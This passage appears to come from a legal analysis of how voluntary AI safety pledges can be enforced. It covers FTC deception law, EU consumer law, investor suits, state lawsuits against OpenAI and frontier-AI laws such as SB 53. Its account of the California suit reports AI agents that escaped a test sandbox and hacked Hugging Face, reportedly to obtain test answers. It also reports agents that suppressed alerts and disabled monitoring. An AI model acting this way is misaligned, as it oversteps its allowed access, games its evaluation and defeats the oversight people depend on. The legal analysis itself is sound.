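The FTC has sometimes treated a company's failure to follow a voluntary code as deception. In 2021 it settled with Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, after alleging that the company had passed users' health data to outside analytics firms and so broken Privacy Shield's principles on notice and choice. In 2012 it accused Google of tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser after telling them that it wouldn't. Google belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body whose code required members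 to disclose how they collected data, and one of the FTC's charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with that code. A case over an AI pledge would be roughly the same, but about how a company tested models rather than how it collected data. Kelley Drye acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as Google's did, so judges have seldom had to decide how far the theory goes.

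### What a first case costs

Google paid $22.5 million only because it was already under an FTC order from an earlier case. Section 5 gives the FTC no general power to impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement. The agency can seek one if the company broke a specific FTC rule, or knew that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a contested case, but neither is likely for a pledge about AI safety. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's quickest way of getting refunds for customers. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower process if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

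A first case therefore tends to end with an order. The first three Privacy Shield companies paid no fine, according to Alston & Bird. They agreed to report to the FTC, keep records, submit to monitoring and not misrepresent their part in such programmes again. An order can sometimes require more. The FTC told another company, EmpiriStat, to keep protecting the data it had collected while it was a member, or else return or delete it within ten days. By analogy, the FTC might ask Tarn to publish the reports it owed on models that customers had already bought, but it would struggle to make Tarn promise reports on its next model.

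A company's first broken pledge may lead to little more than legal fees and paperwork under an order, which usually lasts twenty years. Breaking that order is far more expensive. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If Tarn were under an order and left a false claim about its safety reports online for a hundred days, it could owe about $5.3 million, or more if a court counted every customer who saw the claim. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an order it had accepted in 2012.

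### The FTC's record on AI

The FTC has not enforced any AI safety pledge. In 2023 it opened an investigation into OpenAI and, according to Fortune (2023), sent the company a 20-page letter asking about its products, privacy safeguards and data security. No public case against OpenAI has followed.

The FTC has brought many other AI cases, and *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reviews the recent ones. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it had been developed on a broad range of material, but the underlying model had been trained mainly to classify academic writing. A media conglomerate and two smaller firms sold "Active Listening", which they said would target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. The service actually consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The conglomerate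 agreed to pay $880,000, which shows that a company may pay to settle even a first case. In each case the FTC could compare a factual claim about a product with the product itself, and none of the cases involved a promise to test a model or hire an auditor.

Meanwhile, the FTC was easing enforcement elsewhere. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to revisit old orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had opposed that order from the start because he thought it was wrong to punish a toolmaker for possible misuse by others.

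After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the FTC opened an industry-wide investigation, which had begun by the end of September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. OpenAI said that it would "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

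The demands also cover marketing materials, and a deception case would start with those. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks that the FTC can enforce the Joint Commitment of September 2026 in the same way. He is probably right about the auditor clause. If a signatory tells customers in February that an independent auditor checks its controls, the FTC can ask for the auditor's name. The promise of "robust" internal controls would be much less useful to it. But the FTC does not have to use the pledge. An investigation into hacking incidents could easily lead to a case about poor security, or to no case. By early December the FTC had announced no complaint, while several state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over what it told users about safety.

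### The European rule on codes of conduct

European consumer law deals with codes directly. Article 6(2)(b) of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies when a company breaks a commitment in a code it has undertaken to follow. The breach is misleading if the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified" and the company has indicated in a commercial practice that the code binds it. As in America, the practice must also be likely to affect a decision by the average consumer, such as whether to buy.

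Tarn's missing report would meet the first condition because anyone can check whether it was published. A pledge to "prioritize research" would fail, as would most of the G7 code, which is largely advice. The Canadian commitment to outside audits would pass because whether an audit took place is a matter of fact. American courts reach similar results through their rulings on puffery. The European drafters wrote the distinction into the legislation, so a company can work out before it signs which clauses might expose it to legal action.

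The second condition is easier to avoid. Tarn could sign a code, tell several governments about it and never mention it to customers. It might also announce its signature on a policy blog that only officials and journalists read, and argue that the blog was not a commercial practice. The directive covers only conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying something to consumers. A regulator could instead use the directive's general ban on misleading information, which covers "the extent of the trader's commitments", but that ban also depends on what Tarn told consumers. The code itself stays voluntary. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case involving the Spanish bank Bankia and a mortgage code, that the directive doesn't require countries to give codes legal force.

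Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove an effect on consumers. The first is claiming to be a signatory to a code of conduct when the company is not. This could matter for the Dumfries House Principles, which have participants but, on the Ditchley Foundation's account, no signatories. A company that advertised itself to European consumers as a signatory would be taking a risk, even if it followed every principle. So would a company that withdrew from a code and forgot to update its website. The third item bans claiming that a public body has endorsed a code when that body has not.

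Despite the clear wording, cases about broken commitments are hard to find. In one of the better examples, a consumer association in Hamburg, Germany, sued the supermarket chain Lidl in 2010. Lidl had advertised fair working conditions at its suppliers and its membership of an industry scheme on labour standards. The association relied on interviews with workers in Bangladeshi factories. Lidl withdrew the advertising within weeks, so no court had to rule. The complaint was about the workers' conditions, but the association won only a change to the advertisements.

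Europe has some advantages over the American system. In many countries an authority can fine a company for a first breach, and in large cross-border cases the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries affected. Consumers can claim remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. In Germany, competitors can sue too. A developer that pays for outside testing has good reason to sue a competitor that falsely claims to do the same, and is more likely than a customer to notice the false claim.

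### Investors

A broken safety promise can also mislead people who buy a company's shares. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material (important to a reasonable investor), and that they relied on it and lost money as a result.

Investors who sue over broken codes of ethics mostly lose. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly promoted the company's standards of business conduct. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken them, and the share price fell. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the shareholders' case because such a code is "inherently aspirational". It sets out how a company wants its people to behave, and no sensible investor takes it as a guarantee that they will. Another appeals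 court reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), where a health insurer had described its commitment to integrity and legal compliance while regulators were finding serious failings in its Medicare business. These rulings make sense because American rules push listed companies to publish codes of ethics, and treating those codes as guarantees would turn any scandal into securities fraud.

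Parts of an AI pledge resemble a code of ethics, but a statement that outside experts test every model before release describes something the company does, and investors can show that it was false. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that it had an excellent safety record, citing its injury rate. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, investors alleged that the rate was wrong. A federal judge allowed the case to continue in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. An AI developer that published figures on how often its safeguards fail could face the same kind of lawsuit, and the figures would be more useful to the public than anything in a code of ethics.

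When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it gained public shareholders with wider rights than its private backers had. Those backers could already have sued for fraud, but they were relatively few and could ask for documents before investing. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration papers without proving that Anthropic knew it was false. American law gives listed companies some protection for forward-looking statements, but that protection excludes initial public offerings. A sentence about how Anthropic will test future models may therefore be riskier in its prospectus than in next year's annual report, although courts still give weight to specific warnings beside it. For statements made after the offering, courts often presume that the market price reflected what a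 company said in public, so shareholders can sue over a pledge they never read.

An investor who sues over a broken pledge still needs a loss. If Anthropic skipped an audit and nobody found out, the share price wouldn't move. Section 11 damages depend on the shares being worth less than the buyer paid, counting the price paid only up to the offer price, so a buyer whose shares have gained value usually has nothing to claim. Investors might even welcome the earlier launch that a skipped audit made possible. The warning about catastrophic risks in Anthropic's prospectus will also give it some protection in court, but that protection has limits. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a security risk as something that might happen when, they alleged, it already had.

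### Business customers

AI companies sell much of what they make to other businesses, and in the United States those businesses can count as consumers. The buyers of "Active Listening" were businesses that wanted to advertise. In another case that DiResta describes, the FTC obtained a proposed $18 million judgment against Air AI for misleading entrepreneurs and small firms.

A large bank is a less sympathetic victim. The FTC would ask what a reasonable bank would have understood, and a reasonable bank would have had its lawyers read the line about scope. But it would be much easier to show that the pledge was material. Banks send suppliers questionnaires before they buy, and if the bank had asked whether an outsider tests the model, the FTC would not need a survey to show that the bank cared about the answer.

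The European directive protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. Businesses have to rely on their contracts or on a separate directive on misleading advertising, which has no clause on codes of conduct. A hospital that chose Tarn's model because of the pledge would have a weaker claim under EU law than a patient who pays for Tarn's chatbot at home.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not protect commercial speech (roughly, speech that proposes a sale) if it is misleading. It strongly protects political speech, including much that is false. A safety pledge can look like either kind of speech. It reassures customers, but companies also sign pledges to influence legislators, often with politicians present.

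The best-known case on the boundary between commercial and political speech is *Nike v. Kasky*. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using sweatshops, and Nike defended its factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that these statements were false. Nike said that it was taking part in a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled against Nike by four votes to three, treating the statements as commercial because a business had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. An AI company could still argue in another court that its speech at a White House ceremony was political, though it would be harder to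 argue this about a product page.

The argument has revived because of a separate policy statement the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026. The FTC says that, under the statement, AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Inside Privacy (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order and contrasts it with the FTC's earlier AI cases, which were largely about what companies claimed their products could do. A company could protect itself by clearly disclosing that its system puts another objective ahead of what users ask for.

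In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the FTC would become a judge of which AI answers are true. They compare this to an agency ordering a newspaper to drop its slant or print a disclaimer. But they accept that the FTC has "ample authority" over what AI companies say about security and in their marketing. A pledge to hire an auditor falls within that authority, because the FTC can check whether the auditor exists without reading the model's output. The groups add that the normal remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, and they oppose using deception law to dictate how a company builds its product. Their position would rule out ordering a company to carry out a pledge it had broken.

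In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), writing for a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, argue that much of what AI companies say about themselves is puffery, such as OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". They cite a 2020 ruling that YouTube's talk of giving everyone a voice was too lofty and vague to be false. They contrast it with a case about a book on diabetes, in which the court let the FTC challenge the claim that a treatment was "scientifically proven", since nobody had produced such proof. A safety pledge contains both vague statements and specific claims, often in the same paragraph, and on this reasoning the FTC could enforce only the specific claims.

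The FTC presumes that express claims are material because a company that chooses to advertise something must think customers care about it. Szóka and colleagues argue that this presumption makes no sense for statements a company makes under political pressure, such as at a congressional hearing, and that the FTC could not base a deception case on them. If they are right, the harder a government pushes companies to sign a pledge, the weaker their signatures are as evidence that customers care about it. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the FTC could still try to prove materiality without the presumption, using surveys or sales records, and a company that copies the pledge onto its product page has chosen to advertise it. But the objection does apply to the Joint Commitment. Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which is pressing the six companies to carry out the commitment.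 If his FTC later sued one of them for breaking it, the company could say that it had been speaking to him and not to its customers.

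## The state lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements

The FTC has not yet sued an AI company over a safety promise, but several states have sued OpenAI over its safety statements. Florida sued in June 2026 over what the company tells people about ChatGPT, and eight more states sued in October. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit that comes closest to testing a voluntary pledge, because it concerns what OpenAI said about how it tests its models internally. OpenAI has confirmed some of the facts, but the rest remain allegations until a court rules.

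### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products use. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

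OpenAI does not dispute the outline of events. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the company acknowledged in an August report that its models had got online despite its controls, and said they were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. California alleges that roughly 700 agents took part.

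The most important fact for a dispute about promises is that OpenAI, by its own account, learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said OpenAI might have broken laws that protect consumers and personal data. They told the company to preserve documents in eleven categories and not to punish staff who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show the tests were under control. The letter could not force OpenAI to do any of this, but the attorneys general warned that a court might penalise the company for losing evidence.

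The letter alleges that the tests were dangerous, not that OpenAI broke a promise. But the eleven categories include OpenAI's policies for safe testing and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards. If those files showed engineers asking for more monitoring, and managers refusing, in the same month that the company told the public its monitoring was strict, they would be the kind of evidence of bad faith that outsiders almost never see.

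Bonta, a Democrat, had opened his own investigation by early September. He already had some leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, explains that he cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with it. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. His office served a subpoena at the end of September and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

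The state says the subpoena produced very little: public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta sued less than seven weeks after the subpoena. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident.

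### The assurances California relies on

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by summarising what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI said it had appropriate safeguards throughout development and monitored its models robustly. It also said it tested them under strict control and constant oversight, in research environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

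These are the state's paraphrases, and the case may depend on OpenAI's exact words. A statement such as "We monitor our models closely" would be hard to disprove, since OpenAI could show that it had monitoring software and paid people to read the alerts. If OpenAI wrote that staff watch every test, the state would come close to disproving it by showing that hundreds of agents attacked another company for a few days unobserved.

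The state alleges that, despite these assurances, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with models, and that for weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though the complaint's opening summary doesn't name them. Such a breach would help the state's case, even though breaking an internal policy doesn't deceive customers who have never heard of it. The policy is evidence of what OpenAI thought a safe test required, and a company that tells the public it has strict procedures is implying that it follows them.

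Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's later announcement, in October, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The statute is section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state need only show that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. This is close to the FTC's test for deception, but the state can ask for penalties on a first violation.

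California is also a good place to bring this claim. The California Supreme Court ruled against Nike under the same statute over statements about its factories, and that ruling binds the San Francisco court hearing the OpenAI case. OpenAI's statements, like Nike's, were about its own operations, so OpenAI would have a harder time calling them political speech there than in a state without such a ruling.

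The state will probably have difficulty proving that OpenAI's safety statements were material to customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to plan dinner faces no special risk from those experiments and may never have wondered how OpenAI conducts them. A bank that lets OpenAI's agents work inside its systems has much more reason to care whether the company can keep track of its agents. Finding customers like the bank would help the state's case.

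OpenAI can also point out that it never claimed the technology was safe. According to the complaint itself, the company has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. I don't think this defense helps much, because a warning about a danger doesn't cancel an assurance that the company has it under control. The warning might even make customers rely on the assurance more.

### Why the state added public nuisance

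The suit's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. In California, that is roughly something harmful or obstructive that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. Bonta argues that the tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that these people shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

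The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so the state can still try to prove that the testing was dangerous even if the judge decides that OpenAI's assurances were too vague to mislead anyone. If OpenAI instead persuades the judge that it has since fixed its test environment and that no nuisance remains to be ended, the state can still pursue the deception claim, because OpenAI's earlier statements could have been misleading when it made them.

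Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies over lead paint, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes knowing it was poisonous. The companies settled for $305 million two years later. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. OpenAI was running the models that escaped and hadn't sold them, which makes it more like the factory than the paint companies and probably helps the state.

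### What the state is asking for

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and change its business practices. He also wants the company to return money or give up profits from the practices, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes.

The statute sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, so the total penalty depends mostly on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of the 80 admitted losses of control is one violation, the most OpenAI could owe is about $200,000, a negligible amount for the company. If the judge instead counts the people who saw a misleading page, and a million Californians did, the maximum is $2.5 billion. The judge can go well below the maximum and has to consider the company's wealth and how serious and wilful the misconduct was, so it would matter whether OpenAI ignored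 a warning or missed it.

In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted misleading communications, such as brochures and instructions, as violations and set the penalty at $1,250 each. Counting violations this way could also produce a high number for a safety page on a popular website.

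The profits OpenAI would give up are harder to identify. Nobody was paying for the experimental models when they escaped. The state might argue that careless testing let OpenAI release later products sooner, but the profit from that would be very hard to estimate.

The order to change practices could matter more than the money. On the deception claim alone, OpenAI might satisfy a court by correcting its statements. A nuisance order could require the company to have someone monitor every hacking test. But the court would impose that requirement because unmonitored tests are dangerous, and could impose it on a developer that had never made a promise.

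### The law missing from the caption

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint does not cite the act, and the opening pages do not mention it. The caption also does not include a claim for breach of the 2025 restructuring agreement.

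It is sensible to begin with the older law. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, and the state might struggle to show that a break-in that injured nobody qualifies. Judges also have decades of rulings on section 17200 to draw on and almost none on SB 53. The state might still be able to use SB 53 later if OpenAI's files show that the company violated it, because section 17200 bans "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another statute.

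OpenAI also seems to think that SB 53 needs improvement. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It would be unfair to treat this request as an admission that OpenAI had broken the law or found a gap in it.

The state's choice matters for voluntary pledges because every American state has a general law against deceptive business practices, but very few have anything like SB 53. A ruling that ordinary consumer law covers statements about AI testing would help prosecutors in states whose legislatures have not acted.

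### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the company will keep working with Bonta's office.

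Other companies have had similar incidents. But Bonta can sue one company without suing them all, and if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The improvements are a better answer to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim, since they don't affect whether OpenAI's statements were true before July. Pusateri was speaking to a reporter, and OpenAI's lawyers may make different arguments in court.

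The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* reports that Bonta was still saying in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The court had not ruled in the case by early December, which is normal because a defendant in a California court ordinarily has thirty days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Florida's case about ChatGPT

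Florida sued on 1 June, before the break-in, and its case concerns the product that the public uses. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines a claim under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act with a public nuisance claim, as California's does. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as trustworthy and safe.

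The complaint reproduces a good deal of OpenAI's advertising. On its website, the company calls safety "core to our mission". It also assured parents in posts that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. One campaign showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and other posts encouraged people to trust it to manage their healthcare. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". According to the complaint, the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

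Some of this is probably puffery. No sensible person believes they are literally buying a team of scientists, and a company can call safety its mission while doing a poor job of it. The messages to parents are more serious because a parent deciding whether to let a thirteen-year-old use a chatbot cares whether it is safe. Florida should therefore have far less trouble than California in showing materiality, and it can also compare the messages with records of what ChatGPT told teenagers.

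Florida's evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable is mixed. The state cites a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. But the study covered several companies' products and only questions about news, so it provides little evidence about ChatGPT's answers on farming or parenting. OpenAI can also reply that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. Florida would then have to argue that a line of small print doesn't correct the impression left by the advertisements, an argument consumer agencies often win.

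Florida's penalties are higher, at up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The state is also suing Altman personally, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and approved the deceptive conduct. Chief executives have personally signed several AI pledges, including the Joint Commitment. If a court made Altman pay for what his company told parents, other chief executives would have good reason to check whether their companies keep the pledges they signed.

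The eight states that sued on 14 October make claims much like Florida's. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states coordinated their cases and share lawyers but filed separately, and that large passages of the complaints are identical. Six of the eight had signed the August letter about the break-in. But the lawsuits are about the harm the states say ChatGPT does to children and to adults who rely on its advice, a kind of injury a jury can understand without hearing about a test environment.

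### Suing over warnings instead of assurances

Four days before California filed, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same section 17200. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to the companies' statements. It quotes executives on the dangers of AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and adds that the companies "are not wrong". It alleges that they understood the danger, publicly acknowledged it and carried on anyway.

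So a company can be sued for reassuring the public and also for alarming it. This is consistent because a practice can be unfair under section 17200 even if the company was honest about it. Anthropic's candour protects it against a claim that it hid the risk, but not against a claim that it shouldn't take the risk at all.

Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, as private plaintiffs under this law have had to do since 2004. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to rely on staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy. The groups are asking a court to act largely against harm that hasn't happened yet, while California can at least point to a completed break-in and a named victim. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* were cautious about suits over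 future harm.

### What a ruling would mean for other pledges

If California wins on deception, companies will know that an assurance about their internal testing can cost them money even when it concerns models that no customer has used. Companies that describe specific practices would be the most exposed. The Joint Commitment came too late to cover the July break-in, but its signatories promised controls to ensure that their models do not enter technical systems "in unintended ways". If another company's agents did so next spring, a prosecutor could compare that promise with the incident report, but would still have to connect it to something the company had told its customers.

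A win on nuisance alone would be important for AI safety but nearly irrelevant to enforcing pledges, because the court would have decided only that OpenAI's tests were dangerous. People who read in the news that OpenAI had lost could easily conclude, wrongly, that the court had held it to its promises.

California could also lose, and the consequences would depend on why. If it failed to prove that OpenAI's monitoring was worse than advertised, the law would stay as it is. If the judge finds the assurances too vague, companies will learn to keep them vague. The worst result for people who want to enforce pledges would be a ruling that customers don't care how a developer tests unreleased models. Most frontier safety promises are about protecting strangers from an attack or an epidemic, so that reasoning would put many of them beyond the reach of consumer law.

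Florida's case is a less useful test, because a seller that tells parents a product is safe for children has long risked a lawsuit if it isn't. A victory for Florida would confirm that this also applies to chatbots.

Either case could settle before a court rules. OpenAI might agree to independent checks on its tests and pay a sum without admitting wrongdoing. The state could enforce that agreement against OpenAI, but other companies would still not know whether their pledges bind them.

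## Laws that make companies follow their own published frameworks

California's deception claim against OpenAI depends partly on what customers would have believed and cared about. A legislature can avoid that problem by requiring companies to keep certain promises whether or not customers read them. California requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, and fines developers that don't follow theirs.

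A law that makes a company follow its own published framework largely avoids the problem of outdated rules, because the company picks the tests and can change them without waiting for a new statute. The company has little basis for objecting that tests it chose are unworkable, and the law only stops it from publishing one procedure and following another.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, said it "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Under the law, a developer that spends two months on safety tests no longer has to compete with one that promised the same tests and skipped them, though it may still have to compete with one that promised less.

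### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and that took in more than $500 million the year before, counting its affiliates. A company with a model that size but less revenue has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

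A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does once it has decided this, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use.

The law mostly lets the company choose its approach. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, writes that it will consider using outside assessors case by case, it has probably done enough to address that topic. If it writes that an outside assessor will test every model before release, it has to arrange those tests, and the state can fine it for missing one.

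The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A model must be able to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A promise to label AI-generated images would probably fall outside the duty to comply, even if Tarn put it in the same document.

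With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, how much outsiders were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. If it does, it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

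The company must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also bans a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it follows its framework. Consumer law bans some of the same statements, but SB 53 doesn't require that the statement could affect a purchase, so a false assurance in a letter to a senator could count. The ban exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so honest but careless statements aren't exempt.

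The exception covers only statements. Suppose a contractor falsely tells Tarn that it has finished the outside tests, and Tarn reasonably repeats this in its release report. The exception covers the false statement in the report, but not Tarn's release of a model without the tests it promised. The state therefore doesn't have to prove bad faith to punish selective compliance.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law has no rule for counting violations, so five releases without a promised test might be five violations or one. Because the law provides only for money, an attorney general who wanted a court to order Tarn to carry out its framework would probably have to use section 17200, the older statute in the OpenAI suit, which covers violations of other laws. A customer who had lost money might also try to sue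 under section 17200, though Tarn would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

Tarn's own staff are the most likely to know about a breach. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and Tarn may not punish them for it. Tarn must also give them an anonymous way to complain internally and tell them every month what it has done about the complaint.

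### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with a close copy of SB 53.

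California and New York impose nearly the same framework duties, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. California requires a framework that "describes how" a company approaches each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires one that describes "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The words "in detail" might help the New York attorney general against a company that gave every topic one vague sentence.

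The bigger difference is that New York creates an office to run the law, inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can make rules, and the developers pay its costs. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company and whom officials should contact, and renewing it every two years. California has no equivalent office. Its Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, but nobody is assigned to routinely read frameworks and check whether companies follow them.

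Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties.

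| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

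Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country. But for most of 2026, only California's law has been in force.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The rating meant OpenAI thought the model might help someone do significant damage by hacking.

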